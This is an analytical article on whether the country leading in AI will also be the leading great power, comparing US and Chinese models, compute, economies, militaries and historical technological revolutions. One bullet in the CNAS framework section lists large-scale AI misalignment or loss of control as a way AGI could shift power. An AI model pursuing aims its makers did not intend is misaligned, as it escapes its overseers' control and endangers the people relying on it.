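# Whether AI Leadership and Great-Power Leadership Coincide

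## What does it mean for AI leadership and great-power leadership to coincide?

AI leadership and great-power leadership coincide when the same country holds both. A country has AI leadership when it has the most capable AI systems and the means to build and run them. It has great-power leadership when it has the greatest overall economic, military and political weight, and other states follow its lead or at least have to take it into account. Neither kind of leadership guarantees the other by definition, though people often talk as if winning the AI race would bring great-power leadership with it. One country may have the best AI while another still has the larger economy, the stronger navy and more allies, and either lead may pass to a new country without the other doing so.

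The leading power is the state at the top of the international order, and the challenger is the state closest to replacing it. A leadership shift happens when the challenger replaces the leading power. Most writing on AI treats the United States as the leading power and China as the challenger. Both countries are also well ahead of everyone else in AI. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (an American think tank), calls the AI world bipolar.

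### Pinning down the terms

"Leading in AI" can mean having the most capable models, making the best chips, owning the most data centres, or using AI most widely in firms and government offices. A country can lead in one of these without leading in the others. Segal describes middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf States hoping for an advantage in just one part of this chain, which would make them less dependent on Washington and Beijing. So the claim that a country leads in AI means little unless it specifies which part.

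Overall power is harder still to measure. In *National Power After AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Daniels and Chang (2021) define power as a state's relative capability to achieve what it wants in international affairs, and doubt that any useful universal measure of it exists. In 1938 Japan had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that challenged the Americans in war. Britain was the superpower of its day when it lost the American colonies. Which state has the "greatest overall weight" is therefore a matter of judgement, and there will probably be years when well-informed people disagree about whether leadership has already shifted.

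Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Daniels and Chang make the same comparison, and note that industrialisation is called a revolution because of how much it changed. The change was not especially fast and came in waves over decades.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most economically valuable cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Henry and Shattuck (2025), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, require a model equal to or better than human experts. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI that surpasses people in practically every field. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature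 review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a dozen such terms.

The choice of label matters for the argument because, by a loose standard, a country could have AGI for years before anything transformative happened, for instance if the system cost too much to run widely. Two people who disagree about whether "the first country to AGI" will dominate the world may have different systems in mind.

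### Four ways the leads can fall

Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, wrote eight scenarios in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. A summary on the site geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens American rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. The table sorts the possibilities by who holds the lead in AI.

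| Who leads in AI | Closest picture in the literature | What it means for great-power leadership |
|---|---|---|
| The leading power | "The New '90s" (Pavel and colleagues) | The two leads coincide, though AI may not be the reason |
| The challenger | "Cold War 2" comes near it | The leads have separated; a leadership shift may or may not follow |
| A third country, or a company | Labs as geopolitical actors (Segal) | The strongest state depends on somebody else's AI, or has to bargain for it |
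| Nobody for long | "The Corked Bottle", or rivals who keep catching up | Other strengths decide the ranking, including how well each country uses AI that many have |

A third country taking the lead looks like the least likely of these possibilities. Segal doubts that middle powers can catch up if building models keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and thinks the gap could widen if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

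A company in the lead is much easier to imagine, because in a sense it has already happened. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The frontier labs also understand their systems better than regulators do. Crediting a lab's lead to its home country only makes sense if the government can draw on what the lab has built.

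RAND researchers distinguish a temporary head start in AGI from lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. A country could be first with every new generation of models and still have only a head start, if its rivals caught up each time before it had gained much from being ahead.

### Three questions that people run together

"Will the AI leader be the leading power?" sounds like one question, and arguments about it often go wrong because it contains three.

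One question is which lead changes hands first. If China overtook the United States in overall weight ten years before transformative AI arrived, the technology would enter a world that already had a new leading power. If transformative AI came ten years before the expected overtaking, the United States would still have its old advantages. AI might help to preserve them or wipe them out, and we couldn't tell which from the dates alone.

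Another question is whether an AI lead produces power. This causal claim can be false even when the AI lead comes first. For example, a country might gain the AI lead and then become the leading power, but owe its rise almost entirely to its factories.

There is a good case that causation runs the other way, with existing power producing an AI lead. A Council on Foreign Relations article on AI's economic winners describes the usual expectation that countries with dominant companies, the best researchers and easy access to capital are better placed to build the infrastructure and commercialise their inventions, which should in turn support growth. Rich and powerful countries tend to have these advantages already. If these advantages explain most of the AI lead, then the lead is largely a result of national strength.

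The most familiar case, in which one country leads in both AI and overall power, is the least informative about cause. It is equally consistent with AI having made the country powerful, with power having produced its lead in AI, and with each having strengthened the other. A challenger that led in AI while still behind in everything else would be a far better test, because observers could see whether it went on to lead in other areas.

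Whether anyone will reach AGI at all is also a separate question, and confidence that AGI will come soon doesn't help predict who will build it. The Institute for Law & AI's review puts the first question under "technical parameters" and the question of who is likely to build advanced AI under "deployment parameters".

### Where great-power leadership comes from

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, is the standard account of shifts in great-power leadership. As Chadwick (2002) summarises it, international politics is a hierarchy with a dominant state on top and great powers, middle powers and small powers below. The dominant state has the largest share of three resources: population, productivity and political capacity (a government's ability to control the resources inside its borders). States grow at different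 rates, so the shares change. War is most likely, longest and largest when a challenger draws roughly level with the dominant state and is dissatisfied with the existing system. Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, in *Power Transition Theory*, stress dissatisfaction as well as equality of power, and they credit the theory with forecasting China's rise as early as 1958.

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that a technology acting on population, economy and political capacity at once changes the sources of power themselves, so treating AI as one more military or industrial capability misses much of its effect. The paper is conceptual and does not estimate the size of this effect. Its argument seems to imply that the same technology could raise or lower the risk of war, depending on who has it. If AI speeds up productivity growth mainly in the leading power, that state moves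 further from dangerous near-equality with its challenger, whereas if the gains come mainly in the challenger, the two states reach near-equality sooner. According to Chadwick, population changes the slowest of the three resources and political capacity the fastest, so a technology that affected governments as well as factories could upset forecasts based on demography.

Resources are only part of leadership, because a leader needs followers. In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025) distinguish leading, or being ahead, from leadership, which they define as setting and enforcing rules and standards that others accept. In their example, Usain Bolt was the world's fastest sprinter for about a decade, but the other sprinters didn't regard him as their leader. Sebastian Coe won two Olympic gold medals, but his leadership came later, when he ran the sport's world governing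 body.

Fang and Zhang apply the distinction to states. Buying or copying a country's products does not amount to following it. Toyota, for example, studied Ford's assembly line closely to beat American carmakers. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had advanced and cost-effective 5G equipment, but Britain, Australia and Canada restricted or banned it after an American campaign. Fang and Zhang consider the European Union ahead in regulating AI ethics, but they decline to call it a leader because few countries outside the Union follow its model. They say the United States attracts mostly democratic allies, while China attracts many developing countries that want digital infrastructure. Some states hedge by working with both.

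If AI leadership includes having followers, as this definition says, then it already includes part of great-power leadership, and the two will coincide to some degree by definition. It is clearer to define AI leadership by capability and count followers only as part of great-power leadership. Fang and Zhang themselves give a reason to keep the two separate: American bans on Chinese technology may protect the United States' technological position while harming its standing as leader of an open world economy.

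### From AI capability to national power

Conversion means turning a lead in AI capability into wealth, military strength or influence. Stokes offers a framework for it in a CNAS report. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting whether or when it will arrive, and examines what its owner would still have to do to convert that lead.

According to Stokes, converting AI capability into national power requires a system that can do specific, valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives. Suppose a model writes intelligence assessments as well as a trained analyst but costs ten times the analyst's salary. Its owner may have AGI by the usual definition, but gains almost nothing from using it this way. Stokes adds that conversion could sometimes prove entirely unworkable.

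CNAS proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or loss of control
- downstream political effects

The list covers losses of power as well as gains. Building its systems first would leave a country worse off if it lost control of them. The political effects can include damage to social cohesion, so Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society.

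The framework also divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Most talk of AI dominance is about the third phase, so its length matters a good deal. Its start may not be visible, since Stokes warns that the phases could blur if AGI does not arrive as a discrete, observable event. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian news account of the report, says that tracking AI is in many respects harder than tracking nuclear programmes, because chips, data centres, energy and skilled staff all have civilian uses and finding them does not prove that a secret programme exists. The two states may also not be pursuing AGI with the same focus. Stokes finds that it is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

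The claim that dominance is not automatic is hard to dispute as logic but weaker as a forecast, since Stokes calls the method "informed speculation" and does not estimate how often an AI lead would fail to bring dominance. The claim's strength also depends on how capable the AI is. Cost and usefulness are serious obstacles for a system about as good as a person, but they would presumably be much smaller ones for a superintelligence. Segal reports that many lab leaders think superintelligence is possible within three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical. In the extreme case, a country could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The uncertainty has led some analysts to stop planning around victory. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic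 Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make avoiding disaster on the way to AGI its first priority, whatever course the technology takes.

The CNAS framework is about how AGI becomes power. In 2021, Daniels and Chang had suggested that AI might change what counts as power. They criticise analysts who picture AI as making each side's aircraft and businesses, say, 10 per cent better, and argue that major innovations have three larger effects. Innovations create new elements of power, as the railway did when it made access to steel vital. They also change the "coefficients", or weights, of old elements. Modern navies reduced the protection an ocean gave a country, and ballistic missiles reduced the protection given by an army still in the field. Finally, innovations alter what states try to do. Before industrialisation, conquering land was a primary way for a group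 to get richer, but afterwards a state could also get richer by raising productivity.

Daniels and Chang expect AI to add computing power, and organisations that can manage data and security well, to the list of national assets. They expect scientists and engineers to count for more, because AI tools multiply what they can do, and population size to count for less as machines take over routine cognitive work. A country's rank could therefore change even if its assets did not. It is unclear which countries this would favour. China would lose one of its advantages over the United States if population counted for less, but China is also ageing, and machines that replace workers would ease that problem. Daniels and Chang also suggest that AI's need for data may suit authoritarian states that already surveil their people, and that medium-sized powers can sometimes adopt an innovation faster than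 large ones.

Their point about goals is the most speculative and has the broadest implications. They suggest that if AI systems could decisively sway mass opinion, China might conclude that investing heavily in propaganda was its best chance of absorbing Taiwan. Counting ships and missiles would then be a poor way to judge which side was ahead.

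## Who leads in AI now, and who leads among the great powers?

In early December 2026, the United States has the most capable public AI models and by far the most computing power for building and running them. China generates more electricity, installs more industrial robots and publishes the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The United States also leads on most measures of overall power, though China's economy is larger when adjusted for its lower prices. The United States therefore holds both leads on most measures, but there are big exceptions.

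### The best public models

Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337. On the same company's Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi 47. The models of OpenAI, Google and Meta all fall between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Fable's first place depends on running it with no limit on how long it computes. At the next setting down, it ties at 62 with its closest rivals, which are also American, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

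A difference in points is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into time. Raschka counts the days since a public proprietary model first reached the Chinese model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before 3 December, so Kimi was about three months behind. On 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the same method gave 64 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model, so an estimate means little without a date.

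Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023 on its general index of capabilities. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier over that period came from the United States. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, measured on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Government testers get similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged one of the two, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest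 closed American models.

The lag varies considerably. In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that Moonshot's previous model had cut it from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the lag could widen to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented Nvidia chips in other Asian countries and American labs were making their models harder to copy. Six or seven months seems a fair central estimate for demanding work, and Raschka's estimate of three months is at the low end.

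Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one) may help explain why Chinese labs don't lag further behind despite having so few chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Past experience suggests that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the lag that Epoch AI observes. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but the distillation figure rests on limited evidence, including experiments published by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

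China, however, leads the United States in open-weight models, which other countries and companies can run for themselves. The best American one on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, has 323 points and is 177 days behind the frontier, so China's lead is about three months.

### Where the figure of 2.7 per cent comes from

In April 2026 news outlets reported that the American lead in models had almost vanished. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web (2026) both put it at 2.7 per cent, a figure from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI calculated the figure from scores on Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A formula inspired by chess ratings turns the votes into scores. In March 2026 the best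 American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the lower score.

Expressing the gap as a percentage makes little sense, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. One could add 1,000 points to every model and all the predictions would stay the same, yet the "gap" would shrink to 1.6 per cent. Only the difference in points carries information. Under the standard chess formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of the votes equal to

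1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 39-point gap implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 contests. Chinese models have closed much of the gap on this measure since May 2023, when it was more than 300 points, which implies at least 85 American wins in 100.

But Arena measures which answer people like better. On an everyday request, two good models may both give an adequate reply, and the vote then depends on tone or layout. Tone and layout matter much less in a test of whether a model can break into a computer system. Stanford HAI also cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site, since companies can test variants of a model there before choosing one.

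The two kinds of measure can give very different results, as they did for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in early 2025. Stanford HAI reported that it was 5 Arena points behind the best American model that February, which is practically level, but by Raschka's method it was 130 days behind when it came out in January.

Percentages from other indices are no better. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8 per cent below Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index and 28 per cent below it on the Intelligence Index, although the same company scored both models on both indices. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. If that figure also comes from Arena scores, the description is wrong, because Stanford HAI had recorded a gap of 0.4 per cent in February 2025.

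### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons cover only released models. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It guesses that this hides about two more months of American lead, which would make China's true lag around nine months.

OpenAI has published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before (lower is better). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads them as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to the released GPT-6.2, and a further gap between that model and the next internal one. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so nobody can convert that gap into months of lead, but it confirms that the best public American model isn't the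 best American model.

Release policy alone can also change the gap between publicly released models. If American labs held each model back for an extra three months of safety testing, Chinese models would appear to catch up, even though the pace of progress inside the labs had not changed.

### Chips, data centres and electricity

The American lead is widest in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be rising. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, uses Epoch AI's data to put it at 60 to 63 per cent for 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent for 2025 and 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received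 18 per cent of the chips by number, so the average chip there is much weaker.

Those figures count chips by location rather than by owner, but the number for ownership happens to be nearly the same. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. Smuggling also makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the country's compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

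The number of data centres in a country is a poor substitute for the number of chips. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, reports Stanford HAI's figure of 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That total counts a small server hall the same as Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's flagship AI centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

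Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan. The share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips. In that forecast, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and would get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, for a total of about a hundred times as much compute. But Epoch AI finds that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power inside China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports.

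China generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with roughly 4,500 in the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this helps Chinese AI much. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, generation per person is still below the American level, and spare electricity is of little use without chips to run on it. Abundant power does let China use less efficient chips. For the moment, chips limit China more than power does, so its lead in electricity would matter far more if chips stopped being scarce.

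### Money, research and use

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. The ratio exaggerates the difference in national effort. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* points out that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison, because public money there finances some of what private investors finance in the United States. Revenue may be a better guide to commercial strength. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

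China leads in research volume. The Next Web's report on the 2026 index gives it 69.7 per cent of the world's AI patents and 23.2 per cent of AI publications. Both percentages also appeared in the 2025 edition, where they referred to 2023 and the patent figure counted patents granted, so they are probably older than the news reports suggest. According to CIW, American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents, which suggests that the average American patent is more influential.

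The United States may be relying partly on past immigration for its AI researchers. The Next Web reports that the flow of AI talent to the country has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. These findings can both be true if far fewer people arrive but most of those who came earlier stay. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing number remain there to work.

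Use of AI is the hardest layer to compare. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against about 16 per cent of working-age Chinese. That put the United States 24th in the world, behind the United Arab Emirates at 64 per cent. But China's official internet registry had counted 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population, more than double Microsoft's estimate. Microsoft starts from data on its own products, which probably miss a lot of Chinese use, while the registry relies on surveys and may count people who have tried a chatbot only once or twice. China could well have more users overall, but it doesn't have the largest product. 80,000 Hours puts the chatbot of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT at more than twice that every week.

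In McKinsey's 2024 survey, 82 per cent of organisations in North America and 75 per cent in Greater China reported using AI in at least one part of their business. This use could range from a trial in the marketing department to a rebuilt production line, so the seven-point difference is weak evidence of a North American lead.

CIW, citing the Stanford index, reports that China accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. The original data come from the International Federation of Robotics, which recorded about 295,000 new robots in China and 34,000 in the United States. Most of these machines repeat fixed movements and use little of what people now call AI, but they matter because a country with many automated factories has more places to use better AI.

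### Economies, armies, allies and money

National statistics change slowly, so figures from 2024 and 2025 give a fair picture of overall power. The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that American GDP for the year would be $30.6 trillion and Chinese GDP $19.4 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy came to $41.0 trillion, about a third larger than the American one. Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as oil or foreign chips, and purchasing-power parity is the better guide to what it can obtain at home, such as soldiers, roads and apartment blocks.

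Market exchange rates also distort comparisons of military spending. At those rates, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put American spending in 2024 at $997 billion and Chinese spending at an estimated $314 billion. China pays its soldiers and shipyard workers less, so the gap between the two countries' forces is smaller than the three-to-one gap in spending. The United States also spreads its forces around the world, while China can concentrate on its own region.

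Russia leads in nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, in January 2025 it had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile, compared with 3,700 for the United States and 600 for China. China's arsenal is growing quickly, and the ratio between the American and Chinese stockpiles matters less than it would with tanks, because even a few hundred warheads can destroy an enemy's cities.

The United States has far more allies than China. It has 31 in NATO, plus Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines among others, whereas China's only formal mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea. But about 70 per cent of the world's economies traded more with China than with the United States in 2023, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. If leadership means having followers, as Fang and Zhang argue, a country that buys most of its goods from China and relies on the American navy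 for protection is hard to assign to either side.

The gap is wider in reserve currencies. At the end of 2024, central banks held about 58 per cent of their disclosed foreign reserves in dollars and about 2 per cent in renminbi, according to the IMF. The dollar's position lets Washington borrow cheaply and impose powerful sanctions, and China has no comparable advantage.

### Gross and net power

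GDP and military spending are gross measures of power because they don't deduct what a country needs just to keep going. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that net resources decide contests between states. He subtracts production costs (the inputs an economy uses up), welfare costs (feeding and caring for the population) and security costs (policing the country and guarding its borders). Nineteenth-century China, for example, had one of the world's largest economies and a huge army, yet lost repeatedly to Britain, a far smaller country. Most Chinese output went on keeping several hundred million people alive, leaving little for modern ships and guns.

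No statistical office publishes net resources for every country, so Beckley approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. GDP stands for size, and GDP per head for how efficiently a country turns its inputs into surplus. Beckley tested the product against past wars and disputes and found that it predicted the winners better than either GDP alone or the Composite Index of National Capability. That index, a widely used gross measure that includes population, troops, and iron and steel output, has ranked China above the United States since the 1990s.

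The IMF's figures for 2025, at purchasing-power parity throughout, give the following comparison:

- United States: $30.6 trillion × $89,600 per head = 2.74 × 10^18
- China: $41.0 trillion × $29,200 per head = 1.20 × 10^18

China's GDP is 34 per cent larger than that of the United States at purchasing power parity, but the United States leads by a factor of about 2.3 on Beckley's measure. That lead would be about tenfold at market exchange rates.

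Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per head, so it equals GDP squared divided by population. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States, so its GDP would have to be about twice the American figure (the square root of 4.1) for the two countries to draw level. Someone who expects China to overtake the United States on this measure is therefore predicting a much bigger change than someone who expects it to do so on GDP alone.

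Under Beckley's formula, a country's score rises if it loses a small region whose income per head is less than half the national average, because the loss reduces population by a larger percentage than it reduces the square of GDP. Such a loss is unlikely to make the country stronger militarily. Income per head also doesn't reflect what an economy makes. China's manufacturing output is well above America's, and in a long war shipyards and drone factories might matter more than highly paid legal work. Beckley's measure is a useful correction to GDP, but it is still a proxy, and the theory gives no reason to weight size and efficiency exactly equally.

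Whether AI leadership and great-power leadership coincide at present depends largely on which of the two measures is used. If countries are ranked by GDP at purchasing-power parity, the leads have already separated, because the United States has the best models and most of the compute while China has the largest economy. By Beckley's measure, the United States is still the leading great power by a wide margin, so it holds both leads.

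### The figures side by side

| Measure | Leader | Size of lead | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model, Progress Index | United States | 368 v 337; about 3 months | 3 December 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, best closed v best open-weight model | United States | 6–7 months | 16 October 2026 |
| Users' votes on Arena | United States | 39 points; about 56 wins in 100 | March 2026 |
| Best open-weight model | China | 337 v 323; about 3 months | 3 December 2026 |
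| Location of AI compute supplied since 2022 | United States | 72% v about 10% | October 2026 |
| AI chip production, Nvidia v Huawei | United States | More than 25 times | Estimate for 2026 |
| Electricity generation | China | More than twice | 2024 |
| Private AI investment | United States | 23 times | 2025 |
| AI patents | China | 69.7% of world total | Probably 2023 |
| AI publications | China | 23.2% of world total | Probably 2023 |
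| Share of working-age people using AI (Microsoft) | United States | 28% v 16%; Chinese data disagree | Second half of 2025 |
| Organisations using AI, North America v Greater China | North America | 82% v 75% | 2024 |
| New industrial robots | China | Nearly 9 times | 2024 |
| GDP at market rates | United States | 58% larger | 2025 |
| GDP at purchasing-power parity | China | 34% larger | 2025 |
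| GDP × GDP per head, at purchasing-power parity | United States | 2.3 times | 2025 |
| Military spending at market rates | United States | 3.2 times | 2024 |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles | Russia | 4,300 v 3,700 (US) and 600 (China) | January 2025 |
| Formal defence allies | United States | More than 30 v 1 | 2026 |
| Share of disclosed currency reserves | United States | 58% v 2% | End of 2024 |

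## Did the leaders of past technological revolutions become the leading powers?

Some did, but being first to invent did not reliably predict which country would rise. Britain produced many of the great inventions of the First Industrial Revolution and became the leading power. Germany led in chemistry before the First World War, and Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but neither became the leading power. The United States overtook Britain partly by using production methods more widely than any other country. If AI follows the same pattern, using good models in millions of firms will matter more than owning the best ones. AI may differ because it can help develop its own successors.

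### Two accounts of how technology makes a leading power

Leading-sector theory was the standard account for decades. The political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson developed versions of it. The historian Paul Kennedy is usually counted with them, although he wrote more about general productive strength than particular industries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, summarized the theory as saying that great powers have become hegemons through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors. Leading sectors are new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the 1780s or chemicals in the 1880s. The country that makes the breakthrough has the new industry almost to itself for a while. Its firms earn monopoly profits, which speed up the country's growth and help pay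 for its armed forces. The advantage fades once other countries learn to make the same goods, unless the leader also gets the next new industry first.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects this account in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that power goes to the state that spreads general-purpose technologies through its whole economy. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and depend on further inventions in each of them. "Diffusion" here means a technology's spread within one country, from the first firms that use it to all the others.

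Diffusion is slow because buying the new machine is only the first step. In an interview with Schneider in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding gives the example of factories switching from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned a system of shafts and belts, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Electricity raised productivity much more once owners rearranged the factory and gave each machine its own electric drive, which also required power stations and a grid. Ding says such changes have often taken four or five decades.

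The two theories make different predictions, so the historical record can help to decide between them.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advantage | Profits from being first | Wider use than in rival countries |
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | Across most of the economy |
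| Whose skills matter most | Top scientists and inventors | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

Both theories are about more than growth, but Ding's claim is fairly narrow. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that the book is about how technology gave Britain its lead in productivity, if technology drove the country's rise, and is not a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. Ding treats economic strength as the form of power that states can most easily convert into others. That is plausible, but a country can be the richest for a long time before it leads in anything else, as the American case shows.

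### Britain, 1780 to 1840

British inventors built most of the famous machines of the period, including Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame and James Watt's improved steam engine. British cotton mills undersold producers all over the world. This looks like a clear success for leading-sector theory, but Britain led in both invention and use, so we can't tell which of the two accounts is right by asking who was first.

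In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), the doctoral thesis behind the book, Ding looks at timing and breadth instead. Cotton took off in the 1780s, but productivity across the British economy grew slowly until about 1830, according to estimates the economic historian Nicholas Crafts published in the 1980s. If cotton profits had been the main cause of Britain's rise, productivity growth should have sped up sooner. Ding thinks the delay fits the gradual spread of iron machinery across trades.

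Somebody had to build, install and repair those machines, and in Ding's account the thousands of mechanics who could keep an engine running mattered more than Watt. *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions* (Sharma and Goswami, 2025), a review of Ding's book, explains that France trained excellent engineers at elite schools but did much less to pass technical knowledge on to ordinary craftsmen. Britain had flexible apprenticeships and mechanics' institutes, where workers could attend evening lectures, and its mechanics could get technical publications more easily. Ding calls such arrangements "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that widen the pool of people who can work with a general-purpose technology.

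Britain did rise, but some of its power predated its factories. The Royal Navy dominated the oceans by 1815, before most of the productivity growth that Ding wants to explain. Industrial technology strengthened a country that was already very strong, so the British case is weaker evidence than it looks for any theory in which technology comes before power.

### The United States and Germany, 1870 to 1914

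In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the world's best chemists, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Leading-sector theorists treat German chemistry as the standard example of a rising power dominating a new industry. Yet by 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain in both total output and output per head, while Germany still trailed Britain in output per head.

Ding's explanation is interchangeable manufacturing, which means making parts so nearly identical that each fits any copy of the product. Workers no longer had to file each piece by hand until it fitted. The method relied on machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely, and American firms applied it to one product after another, including sewing machines and bicycles. Other countries had the leading research centres, but the United States had closer contacts between engineers and entrepreneurs,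 and a practical style of mechanical engineering that was taught across the country, partly at universities that Congress had endowed with public land.

According to Ding, the United States benefited more economically from chemistry than Germany, which had pioneered it. American engineers developed the idea of "unit operations", in which a chemical process is a series of standard steps such as distilling or filtering. An engineer who knew these steps could work in different industries, such as oil refining and papermaking.

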